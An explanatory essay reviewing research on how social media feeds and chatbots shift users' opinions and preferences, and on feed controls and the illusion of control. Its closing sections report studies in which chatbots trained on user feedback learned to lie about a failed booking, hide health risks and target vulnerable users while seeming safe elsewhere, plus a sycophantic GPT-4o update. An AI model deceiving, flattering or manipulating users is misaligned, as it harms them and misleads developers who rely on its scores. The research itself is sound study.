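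This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because nobody turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. Instead, Gauthier and colleagues combined results from two groups who had already chosen different feeds. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics made little difference, but people who choose a chronological feed may also care more about control and react differently to the same posts.

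The opinions might also have lasted without the followed accounts. But most of the opinion change that chatbots produced in earlier experiments faded within months, which suggests that continued exposure matters. To test this, researchers could turn the algorithm on for a group of people, turn it off again, and ask a random half to unfollow every account they had added while it was on. If only that half drifted back towards their old opinions, the followed accounts would be the reason the opinions had lasted.

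The results also cover only X in the summer of 2023, and the company can change its algorithm at any time. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever content was engaging, which happened to be conservative in that setting. If he is right, the same software could push opinion in another direction elsewhere, without anyone at the company intending either shift.

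### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Earlier research suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to switch consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithms to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

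The chronological feed wasn't clearly better for users either. Guess and colleagues found that it showed them more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

It is tempting to conclude that Meta's algorithms had no influence on political attitudes. But almost everyone in such an experiment has already used the algorithm for years. The researchers compare people who stop with people who continue, so they measure what a further period of exposure adds. If the algorithm had most of its effect in someone's first few months, both groups would already have changed, and the difference between them would be zero. Turning off Dina's recommendations after she had bought the Seiko might likewise leave her as keen on watches as if they had continued. (A later section sets out a simple model of such lasting change.)

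Other people's feeds also complicate the comparison, because users can't switch off their friends' algorithms. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that the chronological feeds still contained posts that algorithms had shown to other users, who then reshared them.

We would also expect the Meta result if the algorithms had never affected anyone's politics. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can't distinguish between these possibilities. Gauthier and colleagues could test both directions because a quarter of their participants were already using the chronological feed. On a platform where nearly everyone uses the algorithm, researchers would need to start with new users and keep a random half off it from the first day.

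### Setting a time limit

People can also spend less time on the feed without changing it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, summarise an experiment they ran in 2020 and published in 2022. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each of these, to take effect the next day, and 89% of them did. Over 12 weeks, the group with access to limits used social media 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the others.

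The effect did not wear off during the study. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, so they seem to have valued being stopped.

In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. During the three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. People therefore seem to want to use social media partly because they have used it recently, and a few weeks of using it less weakened that desire.

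Overall well-being rose by only 0.09 standard deviations with the payments and 0.04 with the limits, and the second increase could easily be due to chance. People found it easier to concentrate and reported fewer signs of addiction, but were not detectably happier. The published results include no measure of political or other beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether people who spend 16% less time on a feed are any less influenced by what they see there.

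The main drawback of a limit is that it may block an app when someone has a good reason to use it. Some participants could override their limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it that day at all. Allcott and colleagues favour a short delay because the temptation may pass while people wait. People can immediately override most limits that come with phones, including Apple's and Google's.

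The 89% is also much higher than would be expected in ordinary life, because the surveys guided people through setting their limits. Few people use limits that sit in a settings menu. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Georgetown University report that draws on internal company documents, says Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional "take a break" feature. TikTok's leaders initially required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%. If that ceiling applied to average use, it would have ruled out a tool as effective as the one in the experiment.

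### Leaving altogether

Deactivating an account has shown more sign of changing people's politics than switching off the algorithm, perhaps because it also removes the accounts they follow. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The difference between deactivating and switching off the algorithm is suggestive but rests on few experiments. Deactivation also removes friends, news and adverts, so it can't show which of these changes mattered.

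Well-being again improved only slightly. Allcott and colleagues report an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations after four weeks without Facebook in the 2018 experiment, and of about 0.05 after five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram in the later experiment.

People who quit social media can give up a lot of value. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, beyond anything they pay. Spread across the country's 254 million social media users, that is roughly $200 to $1,200 each. Allcott and colleagues estimate that using social media more than intended costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year. By these estimates, most people would do better to cut down than to quit.

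However, if an app has taught someone to want it, the amount they would demand to give it up partly measures the app's influence on them. People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and others on this trap, in which people keep using a platform to avoid missing out, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Someone who leaves alone loses touch with friends, even if they would all have been content to leave together.

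### Reordering the feed

A browser extension can reorder a feed without the platform's permission, so people can keep their accounts while reducing the harmful content they see. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), 1,256 Americans used such an extension on X for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored political posts for features such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved high-scoring posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

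Piccardi and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100. Moving the posts down the feed reduced exposure to them by 91% and made people 2.1 points warmer than a comparison group (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Adding more of these posts made people 2.5 points colder. People whose feeds had the posts moved down also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling, but not when surveyed afterwards.

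The extension changed how established users felt by changing what they saw. Switching to a chronological feed had not done this on either X or Meta's platforms. The extension removed a particular kind of post, whereas a chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a desktop browser extension to test five ways of reranking or adding posts for six months, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. On average, these changes narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. People became slightly cooler towards their own side as well as warmer towards the other. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension didn't change feeds on phones, so the effect might be larger if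 a platform made the same changes everywhere.

The reranked feeds had little effect on how much time people spent on social media or how much they enjoyed it. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. People rated their experience slightly worse, mainly when the extension added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The evidence from the shorter experiment is less clear. An early version of the paper found no significant change in time spent or likes, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

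People have to trust whoever runs a reranking tool, as they do with software that monitors chatbots. Piccardi and colleagues' extension could make people warmer or colder towards their opponents, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

### A legal right to switch off

In the European Union, people can get a feed that ignores their behaviour without installing an extension, because Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer an alternative recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, explains in a complaint against YouTube that automated analysis of personal data, such as online behaviour, must not decide what people see in this feed or in what order. The feed can be chronological, but it doesn't have to be. Article 27(3) also requires platforms to let people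 change the setting at any time, through an option that is "directly and easily accessible".

There seem to be no public figures on how many people turn personalization off. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the European Commission sought researchers in August 2025 to study, among other things, how often people switch. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 24% of participants used X's chronological feed, but this is a poor guide to wider use because the participants were active American users and the feed had its own tab. Three of the people Li and colleagues interviewed turned personalization off but later turned it back on because the feed had become less relevant and engaging.

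The yearly audits that the Act requires don't show whether the option works for users either. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that YouTube's auditors had checked that changing the settings changed the recommendations. But it criticises the audits it examined for overlooking how people experience the controls, including whether they understand them or notice a difference.

Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved between sections. According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, the option was also hidden behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a general election.

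On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make Dutch users' choices last and the option easy to find within two weeks. Fabbri points out a tension between Meta's arguments that any order should expire after the election at the end of October and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both, the order would have expired long before Meta complied.

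The day before the election, an appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the first ruling, although around 4% of users had to wait until mid-March. Most Dutch users can now keep a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, according to Bits of Freedom's *Where do we stand in our legal fight* (2026).

In March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, at €100,000 a day. It did not rule on the features that people lose when they switch, because Bits of Freedom had made no formal claim about them. Meta had dropped its objections in that appeal to the finding that it broke the law, but said it would contest the finding in separate proceedings.

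Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled by 30 July 2026. The order covers only the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the version available in the rest of the EU. The Commission had still not said in detail what Article 27(3) requires.

The law limits how platforms use people's data to rank posts, but even a lasting choice to turn personalization off would leave in place the accounts that people follow because an algorithm once recommended them. If the results from X apply to other platforms, the right to turn personalization off may help people most if they use it when they first join a platform.

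## When people feel protected but are not

Someone who has turned off personalization may feel free of the algorithm's influence when they aren't, so asking them wouldn't reveal that influence. They could compare their current opinions with their past ones, but people are bad at remembering what they used to think.

### Misremembering an old opinion

Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, asked a class of psychology students in New Zealand how far they agreed with six statements about gun control. A week later, 65 of them read a pro-gun article from an American website. They then gave their current opinions, tried to recall their earlier ones, and estimated their classmates' opinions before and after the article.

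The students estimated that they had moved 0.07 points towards the article on a seven-point scale and that their classmates had moved 0.33. But the answers from the previous week showed that the students had moved further than they realised. Across three studies, Douglas and Sutton found that people underestimated changes in their own attitudes but did not overestimate changes in other people's.

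Everyone in the first study read the article, so something else that week may have caused part of the shift. Either way, the students failed to notice much of the shift. If Dina moves from 3 to 5 on a question but remembers starting at 4.5, she will honestly report that she has hardly changed her mind. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording opinions in advance, but few people record their own.

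### Thinking it happens to other people

According to *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It*, W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" in 1983 for people's belief that the media influence others more than themselves. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, reanalysed the advertising studies from two earlier reviews. When a message was undesirable, people rated its influence on others 0.83 standard deviations higher than its influence on themselves. When it was desirable, they rated its influence on themselves 0.47 standard deviations higher, though that figure rests on only seven results. For public service announcements, they rated the influence on themselves 0.16 standard deviations higher.

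People therefore seem to claim whichever kind of susceptibility makes them look better. A person may be right to think they are harder to persuade than their neighbours, but the members of a group can't, on average, be less influenced than the group's average.

Surveys about AI have found similar beliefs. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans, who tended to think that they used ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than others did. The size of this perceived gap varied with how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not with how much they actually knew. Those who perceived a larger gap were less supportive of government regulation and more supportive of literacy programmes, perhaps because they thought other people needed the teaching.

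Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, found an exception among their 726 respondents, who recognised that AI-generated misinformation could easily influence them too. Admitting that a realistic fake could fool you may be less embarrassing than admitting that you use a chatbot uncritically. Neither survey measured how much AI had influenced anyone, so we can't tell which respondents judged themselves accurately.

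### A slider that did nothing

Feed controls can also make people feel better without doing anything. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, gave people a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts in their feed were, but for some people it only shuffled the posts. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked, and they often blamed themselves when the feed wasn't what they expected. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, put the benefit of the fake slider at about one point on a seven-point scale.

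That benefit almost vanished in a larger experiment by Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro. In it, 762 Americans browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with no control, a working slider, a fake slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale. A follow-up with 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds also found little effect.

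Most people in the main experiment ignored the slider. Among the 28% who used the fake one, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction rose slightly. Having a slider and leaving it alone didn't make people more satisfied, and neither did shuffling the feed without telling them. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the small benefit probably came from expecting the slider to work. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because people chose whether to use the slider.

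The earlier experiment may have found a larger effect because it showed people only ten posts at a time. Moving even a fake slider brought up new posts, which is a real benefit to someone bored with the first ten. In the later experiment, people could keep scrolling.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason to doubt that pointless controls easily fool people. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, letting people choose between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made them feel more likely to get the result they wanted.

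Offering people a control can still change what they think of a company. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed all participants identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter. Participants offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't offered it.

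The filter may have raised users' expectations. They may also have rated posts harshly to train the algorithm, which would make the ratings a poor measure of how hostile the posts seemed. Either way, a company that surveyed only satisfaction with the platform would conclude that the offer had been a success.

### More control, more disclosure

A feeling of control could do more damage by changing how people behave. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein compare privacy controls to seat belts, which save fewer lives than expected because people who wear them tend to drive more recklessly. They tested the idea in three experiments with university students.

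In the first experiment, 132 students could answer up to 40 questions for their profile on a new campus website. The researchers told some students that the site would publish every profile, and the rest that it would publish a randomly chosen half. The second group ran less risk, yet they answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. Brandimarte and colleagues attribute this to a loss of perceived control. A lower chance of publication also gives people less reason to answer, but the second group did not write significantly less in reply to open-ended questions.

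The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who could see the profiles. Students worried more about privacy when the site might show their profile to other students than when it would definitely show it to students and staff. Letting staff see the profiles made students less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain. The effect was smaller when publication was certain, and it is unclear whether there was any, because the paper reports a t statistic of 0.864 with a p-value of 0.052, which can't both be right.

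In the third experiment, researchers asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs, and gave them real choices about publication. Some read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Others could answer privately and had to tick a box to allow publication, either one box for the whole survey or one for each question. The share of answers the researchers could publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than in the first group, and 36 points higher with a box for each question.

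Everyone who saw a single box ticked it. One group of them could also allow publication of their gender, age and country of birth, and everyone in that group agreed to release all three, although these details make it much easier to identify someone.

Brandimarte and colleagues argue that explicit control made people worry less and therefore reveal more. Their own figures suggest that reduced worry explains only a minor part of the effect. When they adjusted for how worried people said they were, the effects of the three kinds of tick box shrank by only 12% to 25%. Perhaps students complied because they took the box as a request from the researchers.

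There seems to be no direct replication of these experiments. Masur and Ranzini closely replicated three other studies of what people share on social networks, and about two-thirds of the original effects were significant in the same direction. However, more worried people tended to disclose more, not less as expected. This is another reason to doubt that reduced worry explains much of the control paradox, even if the paradox is real.

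Tucker (2014), in *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls*, found a similar pattern in a field experiment on a social network. The experiment compared generically worded ads with ads worded using details people had posted about themselves. Halfway through, the site gave users more control over their personal information but didn't change how advertisers used it. Users then became nearly twice as likely to click on the personalized ads.

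The site changed the settings for everyone at once, so the study compares clicks before and after the change. But clicks on targeted ads with generic wording did not change, so a general increase in clicking is unlikely to explain the rise. The rise was larger for ads that used more unusual private details. Apparently, people who felt more in control of their data were less put off by advertisers using it.

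### Showing people that they were fooled

If people think persuasion works only on others, a general warning may have little effect on them. This may partly explain why the sycophancy labels tested by Ibrahim and colleagues did so little. One remedy is to challenge people's belief that they are immune, known as the illusion of invulnerability. In 2002, Brad Sagarin and colleagues reported that people resisted misleading advertisements better after the researchers showed them that they had been easy to fool.

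It is unclear whether anyone has tried this with AI. The DISARM researchers came close when they revealed the adviser's hidden aim, but they did so only at the end of the experiment and did not give people a second adviser to resist. The LLMimic lesson had people write persuasive messages but did not show them that a message had persuaded them.

Researchers could test this directly by recording people's opinions on two issues, then having a chatbot with secret instructions argue about the first. They would show each person the instructions and how far their opinion had moved before a second chatbot argued about the other issue. A comparison group would read only a general warning between the two conversations. But many people would not have moved much, and some would have moved because they heard a good argument. Telling these people that the chatbot had fooled them would be false, and might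 teach them to distrust good arguments.

### When a control works and people think it doesn't

People can also make the opposite mistake and think a control doesn't work when it does. If pressing "Not interested" did as much for Dina as it did for the accounts in the preliminary TikTok test, she would see about five repair clips in every hundred instead of about thirty. She would notice those five but couldn't notice the 25 that never appeared, so she might well tell a survey that the button doesn't work.

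Hsu and colleagues suggest that low trust in settings may cause a "nocebo effect", in which people get less benefit from a control because they expect it to fail. Possible symptoms include believing that online tracking is inevitable, or that personalized ads continue after someone has turned them off. Both beliefs could sometimes be correct, so they count as mistakes only if a check of the system shows that the setting worked. Brandimarte and colleagues' first experiment is a clearer case of misplaced worry, since students revealed less when the chance of publication was halved.

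Repeated disappointment might lead to resignation, in which people still mind the influence but stop trying to reduce it. This would be especially harmful with a feed that learns from what people watch, because someone who gives up on the controls and watches whatever appears trains the feed to show more of it. But there is little evidence on how often this happens, or on whether it happens because the controls seem to fail.

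Some findings suggest that people don't give up easily. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing controls did little to make people more satisfied with their real feeds, but many people improvised, for instance by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. In Fu and Li's survey, people who thought AI misinformation influenced them more were also more inclined to take corrective action, though a survey can't show that the belief causes the inclination.

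Resignation would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could give all participants the same working filter and tell a random half, each evening, how many posts it had removed. If more of that half than of the other half were still using the filter after two months, people probably abandon it because they can't see it working.

### Setting the feeling beside the effect

The table sorts methods of resistance by their effect on how protected people felt and on measured influence. "Thin" marks a placement that depends on a single study or an indirect measure.

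| | Influence fell | Influence did not detectably fall | Influence not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Felt protection rose** | No clear case | New privacy controls on a social network (thin; clicks on personalized ads rose) | Fake popularity slider, among people who used it (thin) |
| **Felt protection did not rise** | Moving hostile posts down the feed (thin) | No clear case | Existing feed settings (thin; measured as satisfaction) |
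| **Felt protection not measured** | Warnings about one-sided chatbots; tags naming a chatbot's tactics (thin); writing reasons before choosing | Warnings about biased autocomplete (thin); labels for sycophancy (thin) or AI authorship (thin); turning off X's algorithm (thin) | "Not interested" buttons; decoy clicks; time limits |

Moving hostile posts down the feed is in the middle row because about three-quarters of people noticed no effect on their experience of X. This suggests that a method can work without making people feel safer, although noticing no effect isn't quite the same as feeling unprotected.

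Most methods are in the bottom row because researchers who measured influence rarely asked people how protected they felt. Some asked about related things, such as trust in the chatbot or confidence in an opinion. Someone who trusts a chatbot less might feel safer because they are on guard, or less safe because they now see a threat. Even a direct question can be ambiguous. In Hsu and colleagues' follow-up, people with a slider felt more in control even when they hadn't touched it, perhaps because some took "control" to mean being able to change the feed and others took it to mean having changed it.

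Hardly any experiment has measured both whether people feel protected and whether those same people are protected. The empty top left cell therefore doesn't show that feeling protected is a sign of being fooled.

### What false protection costs

A control that works can still leave people worse off if it encourages them to take more risks. Suppose a filter cuts the influence of each hour on a feed by 40%. If people feel safer and spend two-thirds longer there, the total influence is the same as before. If the filter is fake, any extra time increases the total influence.

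Little is known about whether feed controls have this effect. In the six-month experiment, reranking feeds barely changed how long people used them, but anyone who didn't notice the change had no reason to feel reassured by it. The evidence that reassurance changes behaviour comes from privacy research, where people disclosed more and clicked on personalized ads more often. Smith and colleagues' worry that warning tools could falsely reassure people is plausible by analogy with those findings.

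False reassurance can also stop people from looking for better protection. Hsu and colleagues describe Facebook settings that appeared to restrict data to "Friends Only" while the company still shared it with apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Hsu and colleagues also report that some Facebook users thought opting out of personalized ads would stop the company from tracking them. A person who believes that has little reason to install a tracker blocker.

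Still, people may value having a say even when they seldom use it. Hsu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Facebook users took a tour of the site's settings and chose not to change most of them, but were glad to know about them. Brandimarte and colleagues accept that control may be ethically necessary for privacy, even though it isn't enough to protect privacy.

This does little to justify fake controls. A patient whose pain eases after a sugar pill has got what they wanted, but someone who moves a slider usually wants a different feed, and a fake slider gives them only the impression of one. People who value control for its own sake would presumably object most strongly if they found out the controls were fake.

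Hsu and colleagues allow for rare exceptions. A platform might ignore requests to "see more like this" from someone with an eating disorder who keeps searching for diet videos, on the grounds that this person would approve of the deception. Perhaps the person would, but the platform could also refuse openly. Alice, who told her assistant to turn down her later requests for unhealthy food, had at least agreed to the refusal in advance.

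## How an assistant can learn from preferences it has changed

People often don't notice when a system has changed their minds, and the company that runs it may not be able to tell from its data either. The company counts a recommender or assistant as successful when people choose what it offers or approve of its answers. They may do so because it has learned what they want, or because it has led them to want what it was already offering.

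### A taste that moves to meet the feed

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose Dina would ideally like half of her viewing to be repair clips. Call this share her taste, p, so p = 0.50. The app overestimates her interest and fills 80% of her feed with them. Call that share s, so s = 0.80. Two things then happen every week:

- Her taste moves a share k of the way towards the feed, so it becomes p + k(s − p).
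- The share of repair clips in what she watches is a compromise between her taste and the feed, (1 − a)p + as. The app copies this share into next week's feed.

If k is high, seeing clips readily changes what she wants. If a is high, she goes along with the feed when choosing, regardless of what she wants. In the table, k = 0.1 and a = 0.4, and the app's error is the gap between the feed and what she watched.

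| Week | Her taste | Share of feed | Share of viewing | App's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.620 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.620 | 0.566 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.542 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.005 |
| Eventually | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0 |

In the end the app measures no error, although Dina's taste has moved. If her taste had stayed at 0.50, the error would also have vanished, but more slowly. It would have been 0.072 in the second week instead of 0.054. The app looks better at predicting Dina partly because her taste has moved toward its predictions.

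Now suppose Marek starts with the same feed. His taste has always been where Dina's ends up, it never changes, and he goes along with the feed a little less than she does (a = 0.3). Every week he watches exactly the same share of repair clips as Dina, so their viewing records are identical even though the app found his taste and changed hers. The app could tell them apart by raising both feeds to 80% again, because Marek would return to 0.543 and Dina would settle near 0.580. But that test would change Dina's taste further.

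Her taste always settles at p + k(s − p)/(1 − a + k), where p and s are the starting values. This formula makes it easy to compare ways of resisting.

| What Dina changes | Where her taste settles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.543 |
| She goes along with the feed half as much (a = 0.2) | 0.533 |
| She leaves after the first week | 0.530 |
| The feed changes her taste half as much (k = 0.05) | 0.523 |

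Halving a reduces the feed's influence on her choices, while halving k reduces its influence on her taste. Even if she ignored the feed completely when choosing, her taste would still reach 0.527, because she would still see the clips. But when a is above two-thirds, halving it helps more than halving k, because someone who watches almost anything that appears keeps confirming the app's mistake.

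Leaving after a week prevents less than a third of the shift, because most of it came from the first feed. The experiments on X fit this pattern, since switching the algorithm off didn't undo what switching it on had done. But the model makes the shift permanent by including nothing that pulls Dina's taste back. Most of the opinion change that chatbots produced faded within months, so a realistic model would need to let old tastes return.

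### From drift to incentive

The app in this model copies what Dina watched last week and gains nothing by trying to change her taste. Her taste changes as a side effect, and the change stops once the feed matches her taste. Another system could learn to change people because doing so improves its score, and training would then keep rewarding further change.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. The incentive to make users more predictable can stay hidden, with no effect on what the system does. This happens when an algorithm learns only from immediate rewards, because it isn't rewarded for changes in users that improve its predictions only later. A seemingly harmless change in training can cause the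 system to start acting on the incentive.

One of their tests was a simple game in which cooperating lost a learner half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round. Learners trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary ones almost never did. The researchers then trained groups of learners side by side and regularly replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest, a method for tuning software. Many learners then cooperated, even though the reward was unchanged, because those that happened to cooperate scored better and were more likely to be kept. Learners trained with another short-sighted method cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without this selection.

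Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simulated news recommender. Selecting the recommenders that learned best made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The simulation assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, so it can't show how much real readers drift, but it does show that the most accurate recommender can also be one that changes its readers more.

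*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposed forecasting how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. Its designers would define which shifts are safe, then penalise the system during training for causing others. In simulations, penalised recommenders caused shifts much closer to the safe ones. The method needs a model of how preferences produce choices. Designers can test how well that model predicts behaviour, but nobody can check the preferences directly.

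### Training on thumbs and hearts

Chatbot developers have traditionally relied on paid raters to judge replies. Feedback from users is free and comes from the people the company wants to please. But a conversation can reveal what will win over a particular user, while a chatbot usually has no information about a paid rater.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot might learn from such feedback. They trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim it had booked the trip, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

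In another setting, which comes closer to preference-shaping, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. Without being instructed to, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Many more users then went ahead, which raised its ratings.

The researchers accept that this set-up is unrealistic, and most people presumably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. So they ran a version of a therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. An average across all users could easily hide this behaviour.

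Adding ordinary safety training, even when it made up 75% of the data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the models' scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could falsely reassure a developer. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, it led the model to replace lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of travelling. Williams and colleagues had no human users, so their results show that training can produce harmful behaviour when feedback rewards it, but not how often feedback from real users would do so.

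Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a program to predict when real users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot to earn hearts while also scoring well on helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a version trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than a version trained with no weight on hearts. Tripling the weight raised the gain to 28%.

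The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Training the chatbot more strongly to earn hearts lowered its helpfulness scores, and over-optimised models repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart-predicting program also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom like being refused. An assistant that kept its promise to refuse Alice's later requests for unhealthy food would therefore tend to score lower for doing so.

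The researchers treated hearts as a sign of satisfaction partly because hearts predicted return visits. People whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people may come back because a chatbot serves them well or because it has made them more attached to it. The hearts and return visits fit both explanations, as Dina's and Marek's viewing records did.

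OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how approval can mislead a company. OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. After the update, ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

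OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, such as better use of memory, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

Before the release, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's release checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when user tests looked good.

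The episode shows that people can approve of a model that treats them badly. It doesn't show that the model had changed their preferences, since many people probably liked flattery already. It also doesn't show that the model had learned to change them, as Williams and colleagues' models learned to influence simulated users.

### Biases that pass between people and AI

Experiments with people have tested parts of the loop more directly. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

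Another 50 people then did the task alongside this AI. On each trial, they answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They had chosen "more sad" about 50% of the time before working with the AI, but by the last block of trials, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad". They gave these initial answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set of faces, so they weren't simply copying it.

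The AI exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "more sad", the best strategy is to always answer "more sad", and a model trained on labels like these did that. When the researchers added the same bias to otherwise accurate labels, the model's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

A similar chain with only people didn't amplify the bias. People who learned from the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and their answers had no detectable effect on the next group. People who saw the AI's answers but thought they came from a human also ended at about 55%, not 61%. Learning from an AI that seems better at the task is reasonable, and in another experiment an accurate algorithm did improve people's judgement. But people in that experiment thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate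 one, although it had influenced them just as much.

The researchers also tested social judgements with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When asked for a financial manager, it generated a white man 85% of the time. After seeing these images, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. The figure didn't rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

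Glickman and Sharot tested one pass through the loop, from people to AI to other people. They didn't train a second AI on the last group's answers, so it is unclear whether the bias would keep growing or level off. They also studied judgments of faces rather than preferences, although an AI trained on someone's clicks could exaggerate a slight preference for the same statistical reason.

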